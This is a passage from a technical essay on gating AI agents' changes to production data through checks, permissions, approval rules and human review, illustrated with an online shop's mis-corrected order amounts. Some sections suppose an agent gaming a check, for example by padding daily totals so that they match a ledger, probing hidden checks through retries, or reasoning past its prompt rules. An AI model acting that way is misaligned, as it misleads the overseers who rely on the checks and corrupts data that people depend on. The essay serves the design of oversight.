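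The sample code in Sheng and colleagues' GitLake paper calls the verification in an ordinary "if" statement before the merge command. lakeFS, by contrast, runs a pre-merge hook no matter who requests the merge. A check in a script is a gate only if the agent has no permission to merge another way.

The verifier is modeled on proof-carrying code, which was developed for a narrower problem. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted an operating system to run fast programs from untrusted sources inside its kernel, the part that has access to everything. A safety policy might let a program read its own entry in a table and no other, and the program's author attaches a formal proof that it follows the policy. The author must do the hard work of finding the proof, while the kernel needs only a simple procedure to check it. In tests with small programs that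 filter network traffic, loading a program and checking its proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

This division of labour carries over to data, where the agent does the difficult repair and the owner runs a simpler check. The protection against tampering carries over too, because the verifier accepts an altered table only if it still meets the conditions, just as the kernel accepts an altered program only if it still obeys the policy.

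A data verifier tests only one set of tables, whereas a proof covers every possible run of a program, including runs on inputs that nobody has tried. If the verifier passes the shop's branch today, that doesn't show what the agent's code will do with tomorrow's orders, so the owner has to run the verifier again after each run of the pipeline.

The other difference is how closely the policy matches what the owner wants. Appel and Felten (2001) describe the memory safety policy of Necula and Lee's early system as a simple one that limited which memory addresses a program could read, write or execute. A filter that obeyed it could still pick out the wrong network messages, but it could not damage the kernel, which was what the kernel's designer cared about. The shop wants correct orders, and its conditions on row counts and ranges are only signs of correctness, so tables can meet all of them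 and still be wrong.

Tagliabue and Greco say untrusted work can be useful if there is a "hard-to-fake" test for it. A valid proof is hard to fake because it exists only if the program obeys the policy. How hard a data verifier is to fake depends entirely on the conditions it checks. If an owner asks only for 2,000,000 rows with positive amounts, the test is easy to pass with made-up data.

Bauplan hopes to prove a few narrow properties of a query without reading the data. Montana and colleagues give the example of a query that counts rows for each value in a column. If the column has no empty values beforehand, the query cannot introduce any, and a program can establish this from the query alone. They present this as a future feature, and it would not prove that the amounts are right.

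### What each kind of check can find

Checks differ in what they compare the data with, from a list of column types to another company's records. The table below applies one check of each kind to the agent's branch. It assumes the agent selected every amount above 1,000, which included both the 40,000 amounts in cents and 12,000 genuine orders for more than $1,000.

| Kind of check | Rule for the shop | Result on the branch |
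|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | The files have the usual format, and the amount is a decimal number | Pass |
| Missing values and ranges | No amount is missing, and each is between $0 and $4,000 | Pass |
| Uniqueness and references | Each order number occurs once, and each order belongs to a customer in the customers table | Pass |
| Row counts and distributions | Orders has 2,000,000 rows, and each day's revenue is between $100,000 and $500,000 | Pass |
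| Reconciliation with an independent source | Each amount equals the payment in the payment provider's ledger | Fail for 12,000 orders |

Checks of format and schema are the easiest to write because they don't depend on specific values. Katz offers four ready-made hooks, mostly of this kind. They check file formats, forbidden column names, whether a job replaced a section of a table as a whole, and whether the commit has the required labels. None of the four would detect a wrong amount, so his claim that anything on main is "safe" is true only of the properties that the hooks test.

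Many databases have built-in rules, called constraints, for missing values, ranges, uniqueness and references. DoltHub's *Constraints* gives the example of a rule that every employee must be at least 18. The rule rejects an age of 4 but accepts an age of 43 for someone who is 34. A range constraint would miss the error in the shop's $12.50 order for the same reason, because $12.50 is a normal price for an order, even though it is wrong for this one.

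Revenue totals are only slightly more sensitive. Suppose the orders cover 500 days, the 12,000 large orders average $1,500 and all the others average $60. True revenue is then about $274,600 a day, and the branch shows about $238,900, which is 13% too low. A shop's revenue can vary by more than that between a Tuesday and a Saturday, so a check with a range wide enough for normal days would also pass the incorrect total.

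Two of the rules fail on main and pass on the branch, so the change looks like a successful repair to an engineer who compares the results. On main, the $45 order appears as 4,500, which breaks the $4,000 limit, and daily revenue is about $750,000, which fails the revenue rule.

A finer check on the distribution, such as a daily count of orders above $1,000, would have caught the mistake, because the shop normally has about 24 of these a day and the branch has none. Someone has to think of that check before the agent makes the error, though. The shop could add checks for every size of order, product and country, but sound changes would then start to fail by chance. If each of 100 independent checks wrongly fails 1% of sound changes, the gate stops 63% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

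The comparison with the ledger works because the payment provider recorded the $1,250 when the customer paid, and the agent's query did not change that record. The ledger has to be independent of the shop's orders table. If the shop rebuilt the ledger from that table each night, it would contain the same wrong amounts by the next morning. The check also has to compare individual orders. If it compares only totals and allows a 15% difference for refunds and late payments, the branch passes despite the wrong amounts.

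Where such a record exists, the agent could have used it from the start to find the 40,000 amounts in cents. Many tables, such as the shop's product categories or its estimates of next month's demand, have no counterpart elsewhere, so the owner must rely on the weaker kinds of check or a reviewer.

### When two branches pass and the combination is wrong

Two branches can each pass every check and still leave inconsistent data on main once both are merged. Suppose the shop has a table of daily exchange rates and a rule that an order's dollar amount equals its euro amount times that day's rate. One agent corrects Tuesday's rate from 1.10 to 1.20 dollars per euro. Its branch contains no orders for Tuesday yet, so the rule holds. A second agent loads Tuesday's 500 euro-priced orders on another branch, where the rate is still 1.10, and the rule holds there too.

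Because the agents changed different tables, the platform merges both branches. Production now has an exchange rate of 1.20 but 500 orders converted at 1.10, which breaks the rule that each branch passed. A €100 order is recorded as $110 instead of $120. If the average order is €100, Tuesday's revenue is $5,000 too low.

This happens because of the data the check runs on. lakeFS runs a pre-merge hook on the source branch, which in this case still contains the old rate. Bauplan has the same problem because it runs tests on a run's temporary branch. In both systems, the check has passed a set of tables that may never exist in production.

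In an example from DoltHub, every salary must belong to an employee. One branch deletes the employee Jack Baker, while somebody adds a salary of 48,000 for him on main. Each branch follows the rule on its own, but merging them would leave a salary without an employee, so Dolt reports a violation and blocks the commit.

Dolt can do this because it retests some rules on the merged data. According to DoltHub's *Merges*, a merge can violate two kinds of rule, references between tables and uniqueness. Dolt lists the offending rows, and the user must either fix them before committing or override the block with a setting. The shop's exchange-rate rule is neither kind, so the shop would have to repeat that check itself.

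A platform with branches can check the combined data by opening a temporary branch from the latest main, merging the agent's branch into it, and running the checks on the result. If they pass and main has not changed in the meantime, the temporary branch becomes the new main. If main has changed, the platform starts again. In lakeFS, an agent can get much the same effect by merging main into its own branch just before it requests the merge, so the pre-merge hook runs on the combined data. The hook won't cover changes from another merge that goes through between those two steps.

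With many agents and slow checks, main may change so often that a branch never merges. The alternative is to queue the branches and merge them one at a time. When a branch's turn comes, it takes in the latest main and goes through the checks while the others wait. Either way, the second of the shop's two agents gets a failure message and has to price its 500 orders again.

If the checks take ten minutes, a queue can handle only six merges an hour, or about 1,000 a week. The shop could raise that limit by testing several branches together and splitting the group only if the combination fails, or by letting branches skip the queue if no rule connects their tables. To let branches skip the queue, the platform needs to know which tables each check reads, and it may not be able to tell when a check calls an outside service.

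### Retrying until the checks pass

An agent can easily try again after a failed check, which changes how far a pass can be trusted. Suppose a verifier blocks 95% of harmful changes and passes every sound one. On an easy task, 60 of an agent's 100 attempts are sound and 40 are harmful, and 2 of the harmful ones pass. If the agent retries until a change passes, the merged change is harmful in 2 of 62 cases, or about 3%.

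On a hard task, only 2 of 100 attempts are sound. About 5 of the 98 harmful ones get past the verifier, so roughly 5 of the 7 attempts that pass are harmful. If the agent gets a single attempt, the risk of merging a harmful change is about 5%. If it can retry until an attempt passes, the risk is about 70%, even though the verifier is no less accurate. The risk also rises if several agents each try a different strategy and the platform merges the first change that passes. An owner should therefore trust a pass less when the agent needed many attempts.

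This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but an agent learns from each failure. lakeFS lets users download the log of every hook, and Bauplan's error messages name the column at fault. This information helps an agent repair its work, but also helps it pass the check without repairing the work.

Suppose the shop compares only daily totals with the ledger, this time to the cent. The agent's first attempt fails with the message that Tuesday is $35,640 short. The agent could look for the orders it damaged, or it could add $35,640 to one of Tuesday's orders and do the same for the other 499 days. The totals would then match, but the table would have 500 absurd orders on top of the 12,000 wrong ones. An agent might do this without intending any harm if it was told to make the check pass and didn't understand what the check was for.

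One way to catch an agent that fits its changes to the checks is to hide some checks from it while it works. The agent could test its branch against the rules for columns, ranges and row counts as often as it likes, but the shop would compare the table with the ledger order by order only when the agent asks for a merge. If the agent has merely fitted the table to the rules it knows, the hidden comparison is likely to fail.

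How easily a check can be hidden from the agent depends on the platform. Bauplan's contracts are part of the pipeline code, so an agent that edits the pipeline can read them. With a lakeFS webhook, the agent can find the web address and any settings the engineer has put in the action file, but the check's code runs on another server. A verifier in an outer loop, as in Tagliabue and Greco's prototype, can also stay hidden if the owner stores it where the agent has no access.

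However, the agent learns something from each refusal, and after 50 it has learned a good deal about a rule it has never read. The shop could allow two or three attempts and then pass the task to an engineer. It also has to decide how much to tell the agent after a failure. A bare "no" reveals the least, but an agent that made an honest mistake then has 52,000 changed rows and no idea which are wrong. The shop could give the engineer the full list of mismatches and tell the agent only that the comparison failed.

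Hiding a check from the agent doesn't make it better at finding errors. A secret rule that every amount is positive would still pass the $12.50 order. The ledger comparison would be useful even if the agent knew about it, because the simplest way to match 2,000,000 separate payments is to get the amounts right. Hidden rules matter most for tables that have no ledger to compare against, where the owner has to rely on checks of totals and ranges that a wrong table can also pass.

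## Rules on who may merge and when approval is needed

Approval rules cover whether the agent was allowed to change orders and whether the finance team agreed to the change. A comparison with the payment ledger cannot establish either, even if it shows that every amount in the orders table is right.

### Two meanings of "policy"

Vendors often use the word "policy" for both checks and approval rules. The lakeFS product page *Production Data for AI Agents, Without the Production Risk* describes policies that define what an agent may read, write, commit or merge. Permissions like these depend on who is acting. The page also lists "policy validation" among the tests that run on the data before a merge, and the results of those tests depend on what the tables contain.

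At the shop, a change can pass the automated checks but break the approval rule, or the reverse. Suppose a marketing agent notices three orders with wrong amounts and corrects them on its branch. Every amount now matches the ledger, so the checks pass. But only the finance team and its agents may change orders, so the platform refuses the merge. The finance director may change any order. If she loads a file in which ten orders have no amount, her change satisfies the approval rule but fails the check for missing values, so the platform refuses this merge too.

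The two refusals need different responses. Someone in finance can take over the marketing agent's work as it stands. The director's file needs its missing amounts filled in, however many people approve it. If the platform reports only a "policy violation", neither the agent nor the director can tell which response is needed.

Bytebase, which sells software for reviewing and deploying database changes, treats checks and approval as separate conditions. In its tutorial *Deploy Schema Change with Rollout Policy*, a failed check blocks automatic deployment and a person has to step in. The person who requested a change cannot approve it, but may deploy it once others have approved it.

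### Permissions that make the gate binding

An approval rule works only if the agent can't change production any other way. On lakeFS, the shop would start by protecting the main branch. That blocks uploads, deletions and commits, but lakeFS's *Branch Protection Rules* notes that reverts still work, so an engineer can quickly undo a bad merge. Because a revert also changes production, the shop should let only its engineers revert.

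According to lakeFS's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, a merge requires permission to create commits on the destination branch, so the shop can give the agent that permission on "fix-amounts" but not on main. Opening a pull request requires a different permission, so the agent can propose a merge that it cannot carry out. If one policy allows an action and another denies it, the action is denied. This lets the shop grant broad access and then deny it on main.

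The shop should not give the agent lakeFS's ready-made read-write policy, because it includes permission to create commits on every branch. With that permission, the agent could merge into main as soon as the hooks passed. A better model is Katz's example of a group of human data scientists, who can branch from production data and save their findings on the branch, but whose group policy blocks merges into main.

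lakeFS also advertises credentials that confine each agent to its own branch. Its list of permissions supports this for commits and merges, which it grants branch by branch. But permission to write a file names only the repository and the path, and permissions on Iceberg tables apply to every branch. lakeFS may confine writes by some other means. The shop can find out by using the agent's account to attempt a harmless write to a colleague's branch.

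Bauplan attaches permissions to API keys, the codes programs use to identify themselves. Tagliabue and Greco note that removing an agent's permission to merge into main makes human review necessary. This permission therefore determines whether the gate has an approval step.

### The code that produces the data

The shop's pipeline rebuilds the daily revenue table every night, so an agent that changes the pipeline's code can change tomorrow's revenue figures without writing to the table itself. The code needs its own gate, which many companies already have on GitHub, a code-hosting service.

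GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how the shop can require a certain number of approving reviews and require approval from the "code owner", the person or team responsible for the changed files. The shop can also require automated checks to pass and accept their results only from a named app. Administrators are exempt by default, so the shop should apply the rules to them too and should not give the agent an administrator's account.

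GitHub can also dismiss an approval if a later commit changes the diff, or require someone other than the author of the latest changes to approve them. Data changes need the same protection. If the owner of the orders table approves 52,000 changed rows and the agent then reruns its correction, the result may be different, so the approval should apply only to the commit the owner saw.

Agents at the payments company Stripe open pull requests on their own, but a human must review every one, according to an undated Bytebase blog post reporting from a conference.

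### The agent's name on the change

Approval rules and records are only useful if the platform can distinguish the agent from people. In the same post, Bytebase writes that an agent "gets its own identity", but according to its documentation on connecting AI tools, the tool acts as the person who signed in. If an engineer connects an agent through her own account, rules based on identity can't distinguish the two, and the agent can do whatever she can do, up to a limit that the company sets for all AI tools.

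Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends giving each agent its own service account (an account for a program) with only the permissions it needs. At the shop, the agent that corrects orders would have one account and the marketing agent another. An engineer could then withdraw one agent's access without affecting the other agent or the staff.

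The audit record should also identify the run, because the same agent may carry out hundreds of tasks. Bytebase gives all the calls in one session a shared identifier and records the program that made them. Sehringer says that changes in lakeFS "can carry" such labels, so the team using it has to enforce them, for example with a hook that rejects commits without them. It is better for the program that starts the agent to supply the run identifier than for the agent to write its own.

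When the accountant finds the wrong amounts on Thursday, an engineer can use the identifier to list every other table that the same run changed. But the record is less complete for failed attempts, because Bytebase's stored log leaves out calls that its access policy or a permission check refused before they began. To find out how often its agents attempt forbidden changes, a company has to send these refusals to another system, which requires a self-hosted installation and a suitable licence.

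### Approval by risk

If the owner of the orders table had to approve every merge, agents would often have to wait for her, and most of what she approved would be trivial. The shop could instead ask for her approval only when a mistake would be costly. It might apply the following rules in order and stop at the first one that fits:

1. If any check has failed, refuse the merge.
2. If nobody could undo the change, refuse the merge and leave the task to an engineer.
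3. If the table is highly sensitive, ask its owner.
4. If a revert would undo only part of the harm and the change affects more than 50,000 existing rows, ask the owner.
5. Otherwise, merge automatically.

The table below applies these rules to six changes.

| Proposed change | Checks | Sensitivity | Reversal | Rows changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling of product categories | Pass | Normal | Full | 300 | Automatic merge |
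| Correct only the 40,000 wrong orders | Pass | Normal | Partial | 40,000 | Automatic merge |
| Correct the orders as the agent did | Pass | Normal | Partial | 52,000 | Owner's approval |
| Update suppliers' bank details | Pass | High | Partial | 3 | Owner's approval |
| Erase former customers and all old copies of their data | Pass | High | None | 200 | Refusal |
| Replace ten order amounts with empty values | Fail | Normal | Partial | 10 | Refusal |

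Changes to orders are only partly reversible because the refund system acts on the amounts. The agent's change affects 52,000 rows, which exceeds the limit, so the owner gets a chance to find the $12.50 order.

She caught the mistake partly by luck. If the agent's condition had matched 8,000 good orders instead of 12,000, the total would have been 48,000 and the change would have gone live without her review. The limit reflects how much harm a mistake could do, but it is a poor indicator of whether there is one. The shop could also record how many rows it expects a task to change. Someone who knew that about 40,000 orders were wrong could require approval if the count differed from that by more than 5%, so a change to 52,000 would need approval whatever the general limit. This works only for tasks whose size is known in advance.

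A lower limit would catch more mistakes but take more of the owner's time. Bytebase's *Risks Best Practice* suggests treating any update or deletion of more than 1,000 rows in production as high risk. With that limit, the owner would have to review the sound correction of 40,000 orders as well as the faulty one.

The platform can count the changed rows on a branch exactly, but people have to decide in advance which tables are sensitive. lakeFS lets a company label a whole repository, for example as containing personal data, and make permissions depend on the label. If the bank details and the product categories are in the same repository, they share that label, so the shop would have to put them in separate repositories or keep its own list of sensitive tables.

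### When many small changes add up

A row limit on each merge doesn't limit the total number of rows changed. Suppose the shop asks its agent to correct the orders one day at a time, which seems more careful. The orders cover 500 days, so the agent proposes 500 merges of 104 rows each. In each merge, 80 changes are right and 24 are wrong. Every merge is far below the 50,000-row limit, so all 500 go through automatically, and production ends up with the same 12,000 wrong amounts that the owner could have stopped in a single merge.

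To prevent this, the gate can keep a running total of changed rows. If the shop allowed 50,000 changed rows a week without approval, the 481st merge would exceed the limit and go to the owner, after 11,520 wrong amounts had reached production. With a weekly limit of 5,000 rows, the 49th merge would go to her, after 1,152 wrong amounts. The weekly limit therefore has to be much lower than the limit for a single merge for the owner to see a repeated mistake early.

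If the gate totals changed rows for each agent, two agents sharing the work can change 26,000 rows each and both stay below 50,000. A total for each table would include both agents' changes. The count should leave out new orders, because the shop receives about 4,000 a day, and these would use up a weekly allowance of 5,000 on the second day.

### How Bytebase states its rules

Bytebase's *Custom Approval* describes approval rules in a commercial product. Bytebase works on live databases, so approvers usually decide whether to approve a statement before it runs. An administrator writes a list of "approval flows", each with a condition and one or more roles that must approve in sequence. A flow can also require no approval.

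The conditions can refer to the environment (such as production or testing), the type of statement and the number of affected rows, among other things. Bytebase's *Database Change with Custom Approval Flow* includes this one:

`statement.sql_type == "ALTER_TABLE" && resource.environment_id == "prod"`

The rule covers any change to the structure of an existing table in production and requires approval from the project's owner and then from a database administrator. Creating a new table in production requires only the administrator's approval. Alibaba Cloud has a similar system, in which one set of rules assigns a risk level to a change and another maps that level to an approval process.

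When someone requests a change, Bytebase goes down the list and applies the first flow that matches, so the order can keep a rule from ever being used. If the shop's list began with "any change in production needs a database administrator", Bytebase would never reach a later flow that sends changes of more than 50,000 rows to the finance team. Bytebase recommends putting the flows for riskier changes first.

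A change can also go through without approval if no flow in the list covers it. In the tutorial, this happens when a change is requested before anyone has written a flow. Bytebase suggests ending the list with a flow that matches everything else, while Alibaba Cloud's system uses a default approval process if no rule fits. The shop should also check its licence, since custom approval flows require Bytebase's Enterprise plan. Bytebase's *Connect AI Assistant with MCP* explains that the software skips approval on the free Community plan, and an assistant with write access can deploy a change it proposed.

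Bytebase also assigns each change a risk level, which a flow can use as a condition. Bytebase's *Risk Center* says the level depends only on the type of statement. Deleting a whole table is high risk, and updating rows is moderate risk, whether the update affects one row or 2,000,000. Administrators could define their own levels until Bytebase removed this option in version 3.13.0. Bytebase now expects them to put conditions such as a row limit directly into the flows.

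On a live database, Bytebase estimates the row count from the database's statistics and query plan. If it estimated 45,000 rows for the agent's correction, the change would fall below the shop's limit. Bytebase recommends naming critical tables in the rules when the statistics are unreliable.

Bytebase tests the conditions for each request, and for each database separately if a request covers several. If any database meets a condition, the flow applies to the whole request. But if the shop had three regional databases and a request changed 40,000 rows in each, no database would exceed 50,000 rows, even though the request changed 120,000 in total.

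### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

All of these rules depend on the fourth premise, that the agent cannot alter or approve its own gate. The agent must therefore have no write access to anything that determines the outcome, including the checks, the approval rules, the list of approvers, the settings that protect main and the record of who approved what.

Instructions to the agent don't meet this condition. Bytebase argues in a blog post that an agent can reason its way past any rule in a prompt, so enforcement has to happen where the agent can neither see nor edit it. lakeFS likewise calls a request for human approval in a prompt "a statement of intent, not a control". Both companies sell tools for enforcing rules outside the prompt, but the argument doesn't depend on their products. An agent may misread an instruction or forget it during a long task, but neither mistake gives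 it a permission it lacks.

lakeFS requires separate permissions for changing branch protection and for changing access policies, and an agent that repairs tables needs neither. Its checks need more care, because lakeFS reads their definitions from the branch that the agent wants to merge. The shop can deny the agent permission to write or delete anything in the folder that contains them. Since lakeFS grants file permissions by path and not by branch, one denial should cover that folder on every branch.

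In Bytebase, an AI tool cannot change user accounts, roles or most company settings, even if the person who connected it can. With write access, however, it can change approval rules and may also be able to change data directly. Bytebase asks the person to confirm a change to the rules but warns that the confirmation "is not a security boundary". The agent's own account should therefore have no permission to manage approval rules or write directly to production.

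The other premise is separation of duties, the principle that nobody approves their own work. By default, Bytebase prevents both the person who opened a request and the person who last changed it from approving it. Both restrictions matter when people and agents work together. If an analyst opened a request and an agent then rewrote the statement, the agent would be the real author of what went live. In projects created before version 3.23.0, the person who last changed a request can still approve it until someone turns that setting off. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes similar restrictions for code and a setting that prevents changes to the approval rules.

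Someone must be able to update the gate when tables or staff change. A team could keep its checks and approval rules as code on a protected branch, where an agent may suggest a new limit but a person has to approve it.

### Approval by a second agent

Katz allows the reviewer to be another agent. If that agent has its own account, its approval satisfies a rule that nobody may approve their own changes. But the rule exists so that someone unlikely to make the same mistake reviews the change, and a separate account does not ensure this.

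Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of harmful changes (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same changes, the figure stays at 20% and the second approval adds nothing. Two copies of one language model with the same instructions and tables are likely to be closer to 20% than to 4%.

An agent that reviews a change may make the same mistake as the agent that wrote it. The shop's agent assumed that every amount above 1,000 was in cents. A second copy of the model, which reads the same task and the first agent's explanation, may find that assumption just as reasonable.

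The shop can make the second agent more independent by using a different model, although models from different companies may share some errors. It would be more useful for the second agent to take its instructions from the table's owner instead of the first agent, and to have evidence that the first agent did not use, such as the payment ledger. The second agent should be able to read the branch but not change it. With the ledger, it could find the 12,000 bad corrections, but the simple comparison that the shop can already run as a check could also find them, at lower cost and more predictably. A second agent is more useful where no fixed rule exists, for example to judge whether a product belongs in its new category.

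An approval also makes someone responsible for the decision. The owner of the orders table knows what the amounts should look like and has to answer for them. If an agent approves the change, the responsibility falls on whoever set up that agent. If the same engineer configured both the agent that made the change and the agent that approved it, there is no real separation of duties, because that engineer controls both steps.

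The shop would do better to treat the second agent's verdict as one more check. It could block a merge or be one of the conditions for merging a small change automatically. The table's owner would still have to decide whether to merge the change to the 52,000 orders.

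## Human review of a data pull request

The owner of the orders table opens the agent's pull request and finds 52,000 changed rows, too many for anyone to read. The refund system will use the new amounts as soon as she merges. How much she can learn about the change in half an hour depends heavily on what the platform shows her.

### Code diffs and data diffs

A code diff lists the lines of code a change adds or removes, so it shows what the agent intended. At the shop, the code diff is one statement that divides every amount above 1,000 by 100. The data diff shows how that statement changes the table.

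Programmers can often review the code alone, because a program usually behaves in production as it did in testing. Sheng and colleagues explain that this is riskier for pipelines, because their effects also depend on the tables they read. A new query may work on test data and fail in production, and a daily job that failed yesterday may succeed today even though nobody has changed its code. The agent's statement would be a correct repair at a shop that sells nothing for more than $1,000, but this shop has 12,000 orders above that amount, and a reviewer can't learn that from the statement alone.

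The owner should see both the code diff and the data diff, since the data diff isn't enough by itself either. It shows changes from 4,500 to 45 and from 1,250 to 12.50, which both look like sensible corrections. An owner who knows that the shop sells $1,250 cameras can judge the condition "above 1,000" more easily in the code.

Several companies sell tools that show data differences alongside the code. dbt Labs, which makes software for writing pipelines, has a feature that compares production data with the result of a proposed code change. It lists differences in primary keys (the columns that identify each row), rows and columns, and posts a summary as a comment on the pull request. Datafold reports which rows a change adds, removes or modifies, and how it affects the table's structure and each column's statistics. Datadog adds a graph of everything downstream of the changed tables, which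 at the shop would include daily revenue.

For the agent's branch, a summary of this kind might contain the following figures:

| | Main | Agent's branch |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Rows with a changed amount | | 52,000 |
| Average amount | 187.44 | 59.73 |
| Largest amount | 99,500 | 1,000 |

The owner can see the mistake in the last row, where the shop now appears never to have had an order above $1,000. The average is less helpful, because she knows the old amounts were too high and expects it to fall, and the summary doesn't show that the correct figure is $68.64.

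A summary can also leave things out. Datafold lets a team exclude columns or tables from the comparison to save computing time, and dbt Labs says its own platform stores only limited samples of the differing data. If the shop had excluded daily revenue, the summary would not show the owner any change in those figures. A summary should therefore list what it doesn't cover.

These tools all start from a pull request for code. They compare production with a trial version of the tables, but the tables that people later use normally come from another run after the code has merged. New orders that arrive between the two runs can change the result. A data branch avoids this problem because the merge publishes the same tables that the reviewer examined.

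### Does lakeFS enforce approval?

To open a pull request in lakeFS, the author chooses a source branch and a target branch, then adds a title and an optional description. lakeFS displays the differences between the two branches and gives the request a URL that the author can send to colleagues. Because lakeFS keeps versions of files, the difference for the orders table may appear as a list of 20 rewritten files. The owner would then query both branches to see which rows changed.

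lakeFS tells users to click "Merge pull request" once the review is complete and all checks have passed. Its documentation page on pull requests describes no button for approving a change, no list of required reviewers and no setting that blocks the merge until somebody has approved. The page describes a list of open and closed requests, so the team can look up what someone proposed and whether it was merged. Whether anyone looked at the rows is something the team has to record for itself.

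The company knew this part was missing when it introduced the feature. *Collaborating Over Data* (Katz, 2024) lists inline comments, "approval processes" and better tools for comparing large datasets among the features still to come.

A company that wants binding approval in lakeFS therefore has to build it from permissions and hooks. If only the owner of the orders table may merge into main, she approves a change by merging it. If the company wants two people to approve, it could add a pre-merge webhook that checks in its ticket system whether both have signed off on the commit. Because reviewers can modify the source branch, an owner who corrects 100 rows there should have somebody else approve the corrections.

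Bauplan similarly leaves the decision to the customer. In the GitLake paper, Sheng and colleagues call the merge into main a "possible review boundary".

### How many rows to sample

The owner will probably check a sample of the changed rows. If a share p of them is wrong and she draws n at random, the chance that her sample contains at least one wrong row is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the agent's change, 12,000 of the 52,000 rows are wrong, so p is about 23%. A sample of only 10 rows has about a 93% chance of including at least one wrong row.

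If the agent had written a better condition, which matched the 40,000 amounts in cents and only 52 correct ones, p would be about 0.13%, and a sample of 50 rows would have only about a 6% chance of including a row that should not be changed. To raise this chance to 95%, the owner would have to check about 2,300 rows, which would take nearly a full working week at a minute per row.

A clean sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence that a large change is sound. If 5% of the rows were wrong (about 2,000 orders), the sample would still come out clean about one time in 13. Sampling works well for finding mistakes that run through the whole change, but it is poor at finding rare ones, even if they are expensive.

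The owner must also recognise a wrong row when she sees one. If she recognises each wrong row with a probability of only 20%, the chance that her sample of 10 exposes the agent's mistake falls from 93% to 38%, and she would need to sample 56 rows to get back to 93%. These figures assume that her chance of recognising one wrong row doesn't depend on whether she missed the others. If the diff shows only order numbers and amounts, she may have no way to tell that $12.50 is wrong, in which case sampling more rows would not help.

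The shop can help the reviewer more by adding columns to the sample than by adding rows. If the product's name appears next to the amount, a camera for $12.50 is hard to miss. If the sample also shows the customer's payment, she can compare it with the amount without knowing the products.

The rows also have to come from the whole change. A diff that lists orders by date starts with the oldest, and if the shop began to sell cameras only last year, the first 50 rows may all be correct. The owner could add a second sample of the most suspicious rows, such as those whose new amount is furthest from the product's list price. In the case with 52 wrong rows, the owner would probably find them this way in minutes. But if the shop can rank rows that way, it can also automate the check instead of relying on someone to look.

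### How well reviewers find planted faults

Researchers can measure how often reviewers recognise errors by planting some and counting how many they find. *First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether a file's position affects its review by having 106 participants review code with two planted defects. About a third of them found neither defect, a third found one and a third found both, so they found about half of the defects overall.

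In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer helps developers review code. They planted 48 faults in 12 small programs, and 29 developers carried out 72 reviews. The developers started some reviews from scratch. For the others, they received either a review by GPT-4 or a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as an automatic review.

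Developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults whether they started from scratch or from GPT-4's review, although that review already contained 42% of the faults on average. Those who started from the review kept 89% of its comments and found little that it had missed. Their comments clustered on the lines that GPT-4 had flagged. Their reviews took an average of 56 minutes, against 42 without help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

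GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably find more of the faults. But the developers' tendency to look where the AI pointed may well persist, and it could make it harder to notice the faults that a better AI still misses. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after the person has finished. This advice also applies to data tools such as Datafold, which can add an AI-written summary of a change and its impact to the pull request. If the owner read there that the agent had "corrected 52,000 amounts recorded in cents", she might never ask whether all 52,000 were in cents.

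People do much worse when they have to make many small decisions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

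Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It therefore had an interest in the result, and the post does not mention any independent replication. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had little to lose. Still, the decline over a session is plausible, and Anthropic's data suggest a similar habit among real users, who approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure does not show that users are careless, but people who approve nearly every prompt are poorly prepared to notice a harmful one.

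Some users stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The AI news site The Decoder reports that, in another Anthropic study, new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grew with experience.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may be rejecting plans they merely dislike, so this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. It does suggest that people think harder about one complete proposal than about a long series of steps, and a data pull request is more like a complete proposal. Anthropic still recommends human review of Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

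### Where to put the reviewer

A company can review every merge, review only those that a rule selects, or audit some after they go live. The best choice depends on how many changes there are and how much attention each one gets.

Suppose the shop's agents propose 200 merges a week, of which 4 are harmful, and a review takes 20 minutes. The reviewer catches half of the harmful changes she sees, which is roughly the rate at which reviewers catch planted faults in code. A rule flags 20 of the merges, including 2 of the harmful ones. For the audit, the shop picks 20 merges at random.

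| Placement | Hours per week | Harmful changes caught per week | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every merge | 67 | 2 | Before the merge |
| Merges flagged by a rule | 7 | 1 | Before the merge |
| Random audit | 7 | 0.2 | After the merge |

In the table, reviewing every change catches the most harmful ones, but it takes nearly two full-time employees and delays even spelling corrections. The catch figure also depends on the reviewer being as careful with the fortieth request of the day as with the first. If the workload reduced her catch rate to 20%, she would catch 0.8 harmful changes a week, fewer than by carefully reviewing only the 20 changes the rule selects. Reviewing fewer changes can therefore stop more errors, if the rule selects reasonably well.

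The weakness of the second option is that nobody sees the other 180 merges, so if the rule misses a harmful change, the reviewer can't catch it.

An audit after the merge does not delay changes, but by the time the auditor finds an error, people and programs have already used the data. It suits tables where a revert repairs nearly all the harm, such as product categories, but is a poor choice for the amounts that the refund system reads. In this example, the auditor finds only one harmful change every five weeks.

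The audit is more useful as a test of the rule. If the shop audits 20 of the 180 unflagged merges each week, it will find one or two harmful ones per quarter. That is too few to estimate how many harmful merges the rule misses, but each is a change the rule should have flagged.

### Code review under pressure from agents

Software companies have already had to decide how much of their agents' work people should review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one such company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025.

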